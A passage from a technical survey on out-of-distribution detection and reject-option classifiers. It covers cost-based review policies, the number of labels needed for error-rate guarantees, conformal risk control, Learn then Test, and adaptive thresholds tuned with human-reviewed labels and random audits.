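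The break-even figure is slightly higher than the classifier's accuracy on all days, so the reviewed days were no more likely than average to be wrong. The policy had selected them because an error on them would be serious, as Chow's rule requires. With this selection, mediocre reviewers can easily do more harm than good. When reviewers were 70% accurate, the cost was 1.56 a day, more than twice that of the automatic threshold, even though the policy allowed for their mistakes.

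An operator therefore has to measure reviewer accuracy. Lonkar recommends recording how often reviewers correct a machine error, miss one, change a correct output or pass the case on. A single accuracy figure would count a missed error the same as a changed correct output, although the first has a cost of 100 and the second a cost of 3.

If reviewers take the cases with the largest expected saving first, each further case saves no more than the one before, and beyond some point a review costs more than it saves. Yu and colleagues prove this when the true error probabilities are known. With estimated probabilities, the order is imperfect, and no ranking method was best at every review rate. One method worked best when reviewers saw 5 to 10% of days, Chow's rule at 15 to 20%, and a third at 30 to 50%.

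### Ten new river stations

In the same study, Yu and colleagues tested these cost calculations on unfamiliar data by applying the classifier to ten other river stations without retraining it. Its error rate rose to between 34 and 83%. Chow's rule relies on the classifier's own probabilities, which gave little indication of these errors, so it sent only 8 to 36% of days to reviewers. It was not the cheapest policy at any station.

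The researchers had added a safeguard that acts as an OOD detector. It measures how far a day's data lie from the centre of the training data, allowing for how the variables normally vary together. If the distance exceeds that of 95% of the training data, the policy treats the chance of error as at least one half. At these costs, and with a reliable reviewer, that always leads to a review.

The detector flagged every day at all ten stations, so the system reviewed every day at a cost of 1 a day, the lowest cost of any option at eight of the ten. This worked well only because the simulated reviewers were always right and always available. When reviewers could check only half the days and were right 95% of the time, the policy cost 1.773 a day, almost the same as Chow's rule (1.778) and less than full automation (1.865).

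The detector correctly identified the rivers as new, but it flagged every day there at every threshold the researchers tried, so it did not separate risky days from safe ones. A system in this position needs local labels before it can reduce anyone's workload.

### From tolerable harm to a miss rate

An operator may know how much harm is tolerable without knowing what miss rate would keep it there. In the running example, the system receives 200 OOD inputs a day. Suppose, as before, that the model misjudges half of those it accepts, and that one misjudgement in 100 harms someone. If m is the miss rate,

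harms per day = 200 × m × 0.5 × 0.01 = m.

With these numbers, the miss rate equals the number of harms per day. A tolerance of one harm in 20 days, or 0.05 a day, therefore allows a miss rate of 5%. The 95% default has a miss rate of about 60%, which would lead to a harm roughly every 1.7 days, about twelve times the tolerated rate.

A 5% miss rate requires the threshold of −0.245 from the discussion of AUROC. At that threshold, the detector sends about 6,040 inputs a day to review, of which 190 are OOD. To keep the miss rate at 5% with only 300 reviews a day, the detector would need an AUROC of 99.7%, with the ID and OOD means about 3.9 standard deviations apart instead of 1.4.

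Every factor in the calculation is an estimate, and some are hard to estimate well. If the number of OOD inputs doubles, the allowed miss rate halves to 2.5% and the number of reviews rises to about 7,200. The OOD inputs that a detector misses are the ones that most resemble the training data, so the model's error rate on them may be higher or lower than on OOD inputs in general. The calculation also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

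It also leaves out ordinary errors on ID inputs. At the new threshold, the system still accepts about 3,950 ID inputs a day. If the model is wrong on 1% of these and one error in 100 is harmful, they cause about 0.4 harms a day, eight times what the operator meant to tolerate. Either the tolerance must explicitly cover only OOD inputs, or the threshold must account for both sources of harm.

Aviation engineers already work backwards from a tolerable failure rate to a limit on a model's error. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) considers a system that detects no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis and alerts the crew. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the image model finds it in at least 6. If errors on the 12 images are independent,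 the model can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and still meet the limit. Pai sets the requirement at 10%.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent across images. Fog that hides a sign in one image probably hides it in the next. If errors always occurred in all 12 images together, a 10% error rate per image would mean an overlooked sign in one out of ten taxi operations.

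The example also shows why an error rate per image means little until someone connects it to a harm. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites an aviation target of one failure per 10 million flight hours and contrasts such limits with the 1% error rate of the best image classifiers on ImageNet. The two figures have different units, so comparing them requires the number of images per hour and the share of errors that lead to a failure.

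### Harms without a price

Chow's rule requires us to express the severity of each error as a number of reviews, and many people would object to doing this for a death or a missed cancer. The conversion is also technically hard because the quantities often have different physical units, as Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) note in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*. For example, a cutting error is measured in centimetres and a review in minutes.

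The usual approach is to bound one error rate and minimise the other. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, describe this as one of two established ways to handle unequal errors. The other is to weight each type of error by its severity. A hospital could require a miss rate of at most 5% and then choose the threshold that raises the fewest false flags, without deciding how many unnecessary reviews are as bad as one missed patient.

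A limit on the miss rate still implies a trade-off between reviews and harm. In the running example, an input that scores −0.245 has only about a 0.27% chance of causing a misjudgement. The last reviews needed to reach a 5% miss rate therefore prevent one misjudgement per 370 reviews, or one harm per 37,000. A hospital may well be right to insist on 5%, but the people who set the limit should see this figure, particularly if the same staff could prevent more harm elsewhere. The advantage of a limit is that doctors can discuss and check a miss rate more easily than the price of a life.

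Bounding one error can also leave the other unacceptably large. Rava and Gang show this with records of 6,172 people from Florida, used to predict whether each would reoffend within two years. A standard method kept the share of non-reoffenders classed as reoffenders below about 25%, but the share of reoffenders classed as non-reoffenders was well above that. When the researchers let the classifier leave cases undecided, they could hold both rates to 25% among the people it did classify. But no threshold can make up for a score that separates the groups poorly, and the classifier left 64% of cases undecided on average, and 96% when they lowered both limits to 20%.

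For ID inputs, the best rule is to accept an input when its error probability (or expected loss) is below a threshold, whether the operator assigns costs or sets bounds. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved this for three models in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. The first is Chow's cost-based model, the second limits the error rate among accepted inputs and accepts as many as possible, and the third fixes the share accepted and minimises their error rate. The models differ only in how the operator finds the threshold.

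OOD inputs add a second term. Let g(x) be how many times more probable the input x is among OOD inputs than among ID inputs, and let r(x) now be the expected loss if x is ID. Franc, Prusa and Paplham show that the best rule flags x when

r(x) + μ g(x) > λ,

where μ sets how much weight unfamiliarity gets against ordinary errors. In the cost-based version, λ is the cost of a false flag. The weight μ is the extra cost of a miss over a catch, multiplied by the ratio of OOD to ID inputs. A detector that measures only unfamiliarity leaves out the first term. A confidence score leaves out the second, and Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that it can then make arbitrarily bad decisions. The classifier may be almost certain of its label for an input that is far more likely to be OOD.

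The formulations differ in what the operator has to know. In the table, the purity of accepted inputs is the share that is ID.

| What the operator fixes | What the rule minimises | Does the best rule depend on the share of OOD inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of a false flag, a miss and a catch | Total expected cost | Yes |
| Highest miss rate and highest false-flag rate | Errors on accepted ID inputs | No |
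| Lowest purity of accepted inputs and highest false-flag rate | Errors on accepted ID inputs | Yes |
| Highest share of all inputs flagged, and a weight for misses | Weighted sum of accepted ID errors and misses | Yes |

The first three rows come from Franc, Prusa and Paplham, and the last from Narasimhan and colleagues. The second row suits a system whose share of OOD inputs is unknown or changes from week to week, but its two limits may be incompatible, as they are in the running example if both are 5%. The last row suits a team with a fixed number of reviewers, and anyone can check the limit by counting flags. The team must still choose how much weight to give misses.

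All four also require some knowledge of what the OOD inputs look like, since g(x) depends on it. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proves that this requirement is unavoidable for a closely related problem. Without assumptions about the data, no method that learns only from ID examples can reliably come close to the best rule for every kind of OOD input. Its method therefore trains on ID data and an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD inputs, which a team can collect by recording what the deployed system receives.

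## How far labelled data can guarantee the error rate

The slaughterhouse manager could set his threshold at 2.5 because only 47 of the 985 calibration scans below it (4.8%) led to bad cuts, just within his limit of 5%. Another 985 scans from the same slaughterhouse might have led to 40 bad cuts, or 60. He can use statistical methods to calculate how much margin to leave for this random variation. These methods work with any model and unfamiliarity score, but they all assume that future inputs resemble the calibration data.

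### How many labels a limit needs

Suppose an operator fixes a threshold in advance, labels m randomly chosen accepted inputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate were b, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − b)^m. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the b that solves

(1 − b)^m = 0.05.

For an error rate below 1%, m must be at least 299, and for a rate below 0.1%, at least 2,995. Each error in the sample raises the required m.

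| Limit to support at 95% confidence | Labels needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The same numbers apply to a limit on the miss rate, but then only OOD inputs count. To support a miss rate below 5%, the operator needs 59 confirmed OOD inputs, all of which the detector flagged. The operator cannot draw them from the flagged inputs alone, because those contain no misses. If the operator labels inputs at random and 2% are OOD, finding 59 takes about 2,950 labels, or ten days of the reviewers' time in the running example. Even a detector with a true miss rate of 2% has a 70% chance of missing at least one of 59 OOD inputs and so failing this test.

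The operator could instead collect the 59 OOD inputs first and place the threshold just below their lowest score. This gives the same 95% confidence, but the threshold is then very low, typically about −0.87 in the running example. The system would flag about 7,900 ID inputs a day, compared with about 5,850 at the threshold whose true miss rate is exactly 5%. With 1,000 OOD inputs, the operator could set the threshold to miss the 38 with the lowest scores and flag about 6,300 ID inputs a day, but finding that many OOD inputs takes about 50,000 random labels.

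### Selective classification with guaranteed risk

Operators usually want to choose the threshold from the calibration data. A threshold that looks good on a sample partly owes this to luck, so the calculation has to allow for the search. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, did this for networks that may decline to answer. The operator states the tolerated error rate among accepted inputs and δ, the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Their algorithm then works as follows:

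1. Sort the calibration samples by score and try the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the accepted samples and the errors among them.
3. Calculate the highest error rate compatible with that count. This extends the calculation above to samples with errors, but divides δ by the number of thresholds the search will try.
4. If this bound is below the tolerated rate, try a threshold that accepts more samples. Otherwise try one that accepts fewer.
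5. Halve the remaining range each time, so that about log₂ m trials are enough for m samples.

With 1,000 samples there are ten trials, so a δ of 5% is split into 0.5% for each. Supporting a 1% error rate then takes 528 accepted samples with no errors, instead of 299.

In one test, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for calibration, a tolerated error rate of 1% and a δ of 0.1%. The classifier accepted 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those, compared with about 6.5% when it classified every image. On ImageNet, with 25,000 calibration images and a tolerated rate of 2%, a ResNet-50 accepted only 26% of test images. It accepted 59% when an answer counted as correct if the right class was among its five highest-ranked classes.

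The error rates on test images all stayed below the limits, but the reported bounds look too tight. In the CIFAR-10 case, the calibration sample contained about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted images. At a δ of 0.1%, the exact calculation gives a bound of at least 1.3%, but the paper reports 0.99%. This makes the claimed 99.9% confidence doubtful, although the method is sound.

### Conformal risk control

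A limit on the average error needs fewer labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from a loss that has a maximum B and never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. For example, the loss might be 1 if the system accepts an input and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. With n calibration samples and a tolerance α, the operator chooses the least strict threshold for which

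(total loss on the calibration set + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B allows for the worst possible loss on the next input. The argument requires the calibration samples and the next input to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The next input is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1 samples, so its expected loss cannot exceed the average that the rule keeps below α.

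If the calibration set contains no errors, 99 samples are enough for a tolerance of 1% and 19 for 5%, about a third of the numbers in the table. But the guarantee is weaker, because it averages over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with 1,000 calibration images and a tolerance of 10% for the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed had a mean of 9.87% and a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded the tolerance. Some of that spread comes from the test images, but a team with only one calibration set cannot tell whether its own error rate exceeds the tolerance.

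The rule also fails for some natural measures of error, such as the error rate among accepted inputs, which can rise when a stricter threshold removes mostly correct predictions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that in such cases the actual loss can exceed the tolerance by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two of their fixes. One replaces each sample's loss with its highest value at any stricter threshold, which restores the guarantee but may make the threshold overly cautious. The other does the same to the average loss, which is less cautious, but its guarantee is proven only as the sample size tends to infinity. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives a guarantee from a stability condition on the rule that selects the threshold. The original rule meets this condition when the loss is monotone.

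### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) bounds the error rate with high probability and does not require a monotone loss. For each candidate threshold, it uses the calibration data to test the hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and keeps the threshold if that hypothesis is rejected. A correction for multiple testing limits the probability of wrongly keeping one or more thresholds to at most δ.

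If the operator tests thresholds from strictest to least strict and stops at the first failure, every test can use the full δ. The operator must fix this order before looking at the calibration data. In the slaughterhouse, with a limit of 5% bad cuts and 95% confidence, the tests give the following results.

| Threshold | Accepted scans | Bad cuts | Observed rate | Highest rate compatible with the data |
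|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 700 | 8 | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.5 | 860 | 15 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2.0 | 950 | 33 | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| 2.5 | 985 | 47 | 4.8% | 6.0% |

The procedure stops at 2.5 and keeps 2.0, so the manager has to flag 50 scans instead of 15. Dividing δ by ten, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do, would raise the bound at 2.0 to 5.3% and force a stricter threshold. Conformal risk control would allow 2.5, because it counts bad cuts as a share of all scans, and (47 + 1)/1,001 is 4.8%, which is under the 5% limit. It limits only the average, which may be good enough if exceeding 5% would merely annoy the manager, but he needs the high-probability limit if it would break a contract.

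Learn then Test can also enforce several limits together. In one of its examples, an OOD detector, ODIN, runs alongside a CIFAR-10 classifier that outputs a set of possible labels. With 8,000 calibration images, the method limited false flags to 5% and required the set to contain the correct label for 99% of accepted ID inputs, both with 90% confidence. ODIN also flagged more than 99% of a sample of ImageNet images, but the method doesn't guarantee that rate, and it may not hold for other OOD inputs. On another CIFAR-10 network, ODIN missed about half of the SVHN images.

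### Conformal p-values and false flags

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study guarantees for detectors that have only ID data for calibration. Converted to unfamiliarity scores, the p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1).

With 999 calibration inputs, a new input that scores higher than all of them gets a p-value of 0.001. An ID input gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, so flagging every input with a p-value in that range limits the false-flag rate to 5%. This rule is the 95% default with a small correction for sample size.

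The limit again holds only on average over calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs, about one team in twenty would have a false-flag rate above 6.2%. In the running example, such a team would get more than 600 false flags a day instead of 490. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that the limit holds, with a chosen confidence, for a team's own calibration set. With 1,000 inputs and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The detector then flags fewer inputs, so it misses more of the out-of-distribution ones.

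The p-values can also limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of ID inputs among those flagged. This is useful when a reviewer has to check each flag, since 86% of the flags in the running example are false at the 95% default. But neither limit restricts how many OOD inputs are missed, because the calculation, like the 95% default, uses no OOD inputs.

### Recent applications

Object detectors, which report only objects above a confidence threshold, have become a common test case. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) reran a method from Andéol and colleagues (2025) that limits a count-based measure of missed objects to 2% on average. With 2,500 calibration images, Andéol and colleagues had measured 1.9%, and Taylor and colleagues measured 2.0%.

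Smaller calibration sets gave less reliable results. On a second count-based measure, also with a 2% limit, the rerun gave 1.5% with 2,500 calibration images and 4.7% with 300. The smaller run also had only 300 test images, so part of the excess may be measurement noise. With ten calibration images, the software correctly reported that it could not find a valid threshold, since the allowance for the next input, 1/(n + 1), was already 9%, above the limit.

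Guaranteeing a limit on misses can lead to many false alarms. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hulsman and colleagues, who limited the share of missed lung nodules in CT scans to 10%. For nodules that at least three readers had marked, the detector found 91% and raised 2.25 false alarms per scan. For the nodules with the least agreement among readers, it raised 118 false alarms per scan.

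The stated level may also apply to a different unit than the operator expects. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) calibrated a detector of robot failures on successful demonstrations. It flagged 0.2 to 3% of normal time steps at a nominal level of 5%, and 10 to 15% at a nominal level of 99%. They call the level approximate because they left out the finite-sample correction. Much of the gap probably arises because the level applies to whole runs, not time steps. The threshold is set from the largest deviation in each demonstration, and a run that crosses it may do so for only a few steps.

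### Whether the guarantee covers OOD inputs

The main objection to these guarantees is that they do not hold for OOD inputs, which are the reason the operator wanted a guarantee. The guarantees hold only if new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data, and OOD inputs are by definition unlike the training data.

This conclusion also assumes that the calibration data resemble the training data. They do if the team sets aside part of its training set, as is usual, but may not if it samples the deployed system's inputs at random. In the running example, about 2% of the calibration inputs would then be OOD, and the guarantee would cover that mixture. The error rate on the 2% could still be high when the pooled limit is low, and a separate limit based on confirmed OOD cases would show this.

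The objection is much stronger when new kinds of OOD input can appear. Fifty-nine Alzheimer's scans can support an estimate of the miss rate for Alzheimer's scans, but they give no guarantee for a different disease. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026), a detector learns what safe inputs to a language model look like and flags the rest. The paper reports near-optimal performance when 1% OOD data is allowed for calibration. But it gives the steady appearance of new attacks and kinds of harm as the reason to learn from safe inputs, and a sample of known attacks cannot represent those.

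One response is to bound how much a shift can raise the average loss. The size of the shift is usually measured by the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. "Conformal Risk Control" by Angelopoulos and colleagues proves a general bound that sums this distance over all calibration samples. If the samples all come from one distribution and the new input is independent of them, adding d once is enough, because the shift can raise the average of a loss between 0 and 1 by at most d. For example, if the share of OOD inputs rises from 2% to 4% and nothing else changes, d is at most 0.02, so a 5% limit on the average loss becomes 7% at worst. For a stream of entirely new inputs, d is close to 1, and the bound allows an error rate of up to 100%.

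Reweighting can do better when the shift only changes how common certain inputs are. If grainy scans made up 5% of the calibration set but make up half of the new scans, each grainy calibration scan should count for more. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee then holds again, provided the weights are right and the same input still has the same correct answer. Their formula also gives the new input a weight. Under a 5% limit, if that weight exceeds 5% of the total, no threshold qualifies and the system has to flag the input. The system therefore flags an input when the calibration set has too few similar examples, but only if the weights reflect that shortage. In practice, users have to estimate the weights from unlabelled data, and Angelopoulos and colleagues leave the effect of estimation errors to future work.

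The operator can also flag everything outside the range of the calibration data, such as every carcass at a distance of more than 3.0 from the nearest training sample. This catches inputs that the detector scores as distant, but not OOD inputs with scores typical of familiar data, which most of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images had. To guarantee that the system flags every OOD input, the operator would need a limit on the miss rate for kinds of input nobody has labelled yet.

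Taylor and colleagues tested whether a threshold set to keep the average share of missed road users below 20% still does so when conditions change. The road users are familiar objects in bad weather or darkness, so this is a covariate shift. A single threshold calibrated on fog, rain, sand and snow together missed 25.1% of road users in fog, where the miss rate exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits. In a second dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36% at night.

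Setting a separate threshold for each condition brought the miss rate back within the limit, using roughly 90 to 130 calibration images for each type of weather. In the weather dataset, the detector then missed 18.8 to 19.4% of objects, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night, staying within the limit produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would make the output useless for most purposes. No threshold could have met a much stricter limit, because the detector gave no usable score to 11 to 18% of the objects.

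This approach also requires the system to identify the current condition, and the researchers' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog. Each new condition needs its own labelled images. Until reviewers have labelled some, the operator has no guarantee on the error rate in that condition and can only flag inputs more cautiously.

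## Adjusting the threshold with human labels during use

A team can rarely collect enough OOD inputs before deployment to measure a miss rate. After deployment, real OOD inputs arrive every day, and reviewers label the inputs the system flags. Vishwakarma and colleagues use these labels to adjust the threshold during use. The operator sets the highest tolerable miss rate, such as 5%, and the procedure searches for the highest threshold that meets it, to minimize false flags.

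### The procedure

1. Start with a threshold so low that the system flags every input.
2. Have a person label each flagged input as ID or OOD.
3. Select each accepted input with a fixed probability p, and have a person label those too. This is the *random audit*.
4. After each new label, estimate the miss rate that every candidate threshold would have had on the OOD inputs received so far.
5. Add a margin to each estimate to allow for chance.
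6. Use the highest threshold whose estimate plus margin is within the tolerance. If there is none, keep flagging everything.

At first the margin is larger than the tolerance, so people decide every case. As confirmed OOD cases accumulate, the margin shrinks and the threshold can rise. The threshold can fall again if there are more misses in the audit than expected.

Without the audit, reviewers would see only flagged inputs, so they would find no new misses after the threshold rose. The estimated miss rate at the current threshold would then keep falling as flagged OOD cases accumulated, regardless of the true rate. The reviewer's answer also replaces the model's on each audited input, so auditing 20% of unflagged inputs corrects about a fifth of the misses.

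### Weighting the audited cases

Suppose the system has received 1,000 OOD inputs, flagged 950 and accepted 50. An audit of 20% of accepted inputs finds about 10 of the 50. Dividing those 10 misses by the 960 known OOD inputs gives a miss rate of about 1%, although the true rate is 5%. The estimate is too low because reviewers see every flagged OOD input but only one in five of the accepted ones.

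The remedy is to let each audited case stand for the ones that nobody examined. A confirmed OOD input xᵢ gets the weight wᵢ = 1 if the system flagged it and wᵢ = 1/p if the system accepted it and the audit found it. The estimated miss rate at a threshold λ is then

m̂(λ) = (total weight of confirmed OOD inputs with S(xᵢ) ≤ λ) / (total weight of all confirmed OOD inputs).

In the example, each of the 10 audited cases has a weight of 5, so the estimate is 50/(950 + 50), or 5%.

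The weighting removes the bias because it gives every OOD input the same average influence. A flagged input always counts as 1. An accepted input counts as 1/p if it is audited, which happens with probability p, and as 0 otherwise, so it also averages 1. This holds whatever threshold was in use when the input arrived, so the operator can pool labels from different weeks to evaluate any candidate threshold. The audit has to be random, because if reviewers pick the accepted inputs that look suspicious, the probability of finding a miss is no longer p, and 1/p is the wrong weight.

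The formula above is the version Yamada and colleagues use. The original paper divides by the number of OOD inputs instead of the total weight. Its proof that the estimate is unbiased requires this number to include accepted OOD inputs that nobody audited, which an operator cannot count. In the example, dividing by the 960 known cases would give 5.2%, a small error on the safe side. The total weight is an estimate of the unknown number, based on the audit. The result can still be slightly off in small samples, but the error disappears as cases accumulate.

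### A margin that holds at all times

The methods for fixed calibration data assume that the operator sets the threshold once, but here the operator reconsiders it after every label. An ordinary 95% bound has a 5% chance of failing at each check, so the chance of at least one failure becomes much larger over many checks. The bound therefore has to be *always valid*, meaning that with a stated probability it never fails, however often the operator checks.

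The labels also depend on one another, because the current threshold decides which inputs people examine, and earlier labels determined that threshold. Vishwakarma and colleagues handle this by showing that the weighted errors form a martingale, a running total whose next step averages zero whatever has happened before. Known results limit how far such a total can stray over an unlimited time. With N confirmed OOD cases, L candidate thresholds and a permitted failure probability δ, they obtain the margin

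ψ = √( (3c/N) × [2 log log(3cN/2) + log(2L/δ)] ), where c = 1 − β + β/p²

and β is the share of the N cases that came from the audit. The double logarithm is the price of looking at all times, and it grows very slowly, from 1.6 at 100 cases to 2.7 at a million (with c = 1). The L term allows for the choice among many thresholds.

This margin is far too wide in practice. With 100 candidate thresholds, a δ of 20% and every input labelled, the margin falls to 5% only after about 13,800 confirmed OOD cases, even if the strictest threshold has missed none. If 2% of inputs are OOD, finding that many cases means labelling about 690,000 inputs, which would take the reviewers in the running example more than six years.

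The experiments therefore use a narrower margin of the same form, with smaller constants and no L term. The researchers chose the constants by simulating 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, repeated 100 times, and keeping the observed failure rate below 5%. The simulation included neither audit weights nor a choice among thresholds, but a fair coin varies more than a miss rate near 5% does, which probably helps explain why the tuned margin held in the experiments. The proven guarantee does not cover the tuned margin. At a δ of 20%, the theorem applies only once c × N reaches about 638, but the tuned margin allowed the first threshold after about 354 OOD cases.

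Always-valid limits need not be this loose. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, derive them from betting. For each candidate threshold, an imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the error rate is below the tolerance θ. Each labelled input multiplies the stake by

1 + b(θ − R),

where R is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and b is the size of the bet. If the true error rate is θ or more, the bets cannot make money on average, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. When it does reach 20, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the threshold is safe.

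For a 5% miss rate with every OOD input labelled, the largest allowed bet brings the stake to 20 after 59 OOD cases without a miss. A fixed sample needs the same number, but with this bet a single miss would reduce the stake to zero. If the threshold's true miss rate is 2%, the stake takes about 250 cases to reach 20 with the best bet size for that rate. The operator doesn't need to correct for the number of thresholds, because they relax the threshold step by step and stop at the first one that has not passed.

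Xu and colleagues also weight each label by the inverse of its selection probability, which may differ from input to input. A team can then label informative inputs more often while keeping the expected share of inputs labelled within a budget. Like the original method, theirs assumes that all inputs come from one fixed distribution.

### How long the first threshold takes

Vishwakarma and colleagues tested the procedure on 100,000 simulated scores with a tolerance of 5% and an audit share of 20%. They varied the share of OOD inputs and repeated each test ten times. The table gives average waiting times. The last two columns show how long it took for the threshold to rise far enough that the true miss rate reached 2.5% or 4%, approaching the 5% tolerance.

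| Share of OOD inputs | Inputs before the first usable threshold | OOD cases among them | Inputs before the miss rate reached 2.5% | Inputs before it reached 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 | 37,534 | 93,011 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 | 32,473 | 53,971 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 | 17,312 | 50,748 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 | 6,500 | 40,240 |

The first usable threshold came after about 354 OOD cases in every setting, because the margin depends on the number of OOD cases, not the number of inputs. The later times varied widely. At 20% OOD, the standard deviation of the last figure was 37,751, almost as large as the average.

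The 95% default far exceeded the 5% limit. The adaptive procedure also exceeded it, though by less, when the researchers left out the margin. With the tuned margin, the procedure stayed within the limit, both in the simulation and on CIFAR-10 images with several detectors.

By the same count, the running example, with 2% OOD inputs, needs about 17,700 fully reviewed inputs before the operator can set a first threshold. That many inputs arrive in less than two days, but reviewing them at 300 a day takes 59 days. Until then, the other 9,700 inputs a day would get neither a review nor an automatic decision, unless the operator accepted them without any limit on missed OOD inputs.

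At the threshold with a 5% miss rate, the system accepts about 3,960 inputs a day and flags about 6,040. Auditing 20% of the accepted inputs alone takes about 790 reviews, more than twice the daily budget.

The simulated task was also much easier than the running example. The mean scores of ID and OOD inputs were almost 2.9 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.4 in the running example, so the best threshold with a 5% miss rate could accept 89% of ID inputs instead of 40%. The detector's quality hardly affects how long it takes to get the first threshold, but it determines how much work that threshold saves.

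A stricter tolerance makes the wait for the first threshold much longer. In a similar simulation by Yamada and colleagues, with 20% OOD inputs and a slightly wider margin, the first threshold came after 672 inputs at a tolerance of 10%, 2,534 at 5% and 66,004 at 1%. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so a tolerance five times smaller needs about 25 times as many cases.

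A smaller audit saves reviews but widens the margin, since each miss found represents more unseen ones. In the running example, auditing 1% of accepted inputs would take only about 40 reviews a day. But at a 5% miss rate, c would rise from about 1.25 to 6.3, and keeping the same margin would require five times as many OOD cases. In the simulation by Yamada and colleagues, with an audit share of 5% instead of 40%, reviewers labelled about 36,000 of the 100,000 inputs instead of 60,000, and the final share of ID inputs accepted fell by less than one percentage point. The waiting time did not change, because people label every input during that phase regardless of the audit share.

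### Relearning the score

Moving the threshold cannot separate OOD inputs from ID inputs that have the same score. Yamada and colleagues therefore use the labels to improve the score as well. Their method, ASAT (adaptive scoring, adaptive threshold), leaves the classifier unchanged, and retraining it is a separate step.

ASAT starts with an existing detector. Once reviewers have confirmed enough new OOD cases, it trains a small two-layer network that turns the classifier's internal features into a new score. The training rewards accepting inputs from the original ID data and penalises accepting the known OOD cases. A hard threshold gives no gradient, so a smooth S-shaped curve replaces it during training. In the experiments with a stable OOD source, ASAT trained the network after every 100 new OOD cases at first and after every 1,000 later.

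The training also produces a threshold, but ASAT discards it because its miss rate isn't guaranteed. ASAT then finds a safe threshold for the new score using the weighted estimate and a margin, as before. It adopts the new score only if that score accepts clearly more ID inputs than the old one. Each update adds another chance of an error from random variation, so the margin also grows slightly with the number of updates.

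With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, ASAT at first accepted fewer ID inputs than the fixed-score method because of its wider margin, but it later accepted more in all four tests with a stable OOD source. When both methods started with the energy score, which combines the classifier's raw outputs for all classes into one number, ASAT improved the share of ID inputs accepted by over 40%. Both methods kept the miss rate below 5%. An ordinary classifier trained on the same kinds of data to separate ID from OOD inputs exceeded that limit, so the separate threshold step is necessary.

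The guarantee covers a more cautious variant than the one tested in the experiments. The cautious variant sets a score's threshold using only OOD cases labelled after that score was trained, and it keeps the old score in use until there are enough of them. The experiments use the same cases to train the score and to set its threshold. The network has learned to flag those cases, so the estimated miss rate is likely to be too low. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge this but do not explain why the miss rate still stayed within the limit.

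A team that wants the guarantee would have to update the score less often. Even with the tuned margin, the simulation needed about 500 OOD cases before it could set its first threshold at a 5% tolerance. If the team updated the score every 100 cases, it would replace each version before collecting enough later cases to set a threshold.

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, also adjust scores with human labels, but physicians review at most 5% of the images. The method selects images just on the accepted side of an estimated boundary, then adjusts the scores of later images by how closely they resemble the reviewed ones. In tests on four medical image collections, which used existing annotations in place of physicians' reviews, the average miss rate at the 95% default fell from 72.6% to 60.3%. With machine-generated labels, it was 70.4%. Reviewing a few images improves the ranking, but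 it cannot guarantee a limit on the miss rate because nobody examines accepted images far from the boundary.

Detectors that adapt without human labels run a different risk, because one wrongly stored example can make further mistakes more likely. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) analyses this risk in detectors that use their own outputs to decide which examples to store. For some of them, the error jumps once contamination passes a critical rate. As a remedy, the paper proposes a standard for storing examples that needs no labels and does not depend on the examples already stored. Correct human labels also prevent one mistake from leading to more.

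### Mistaken labels

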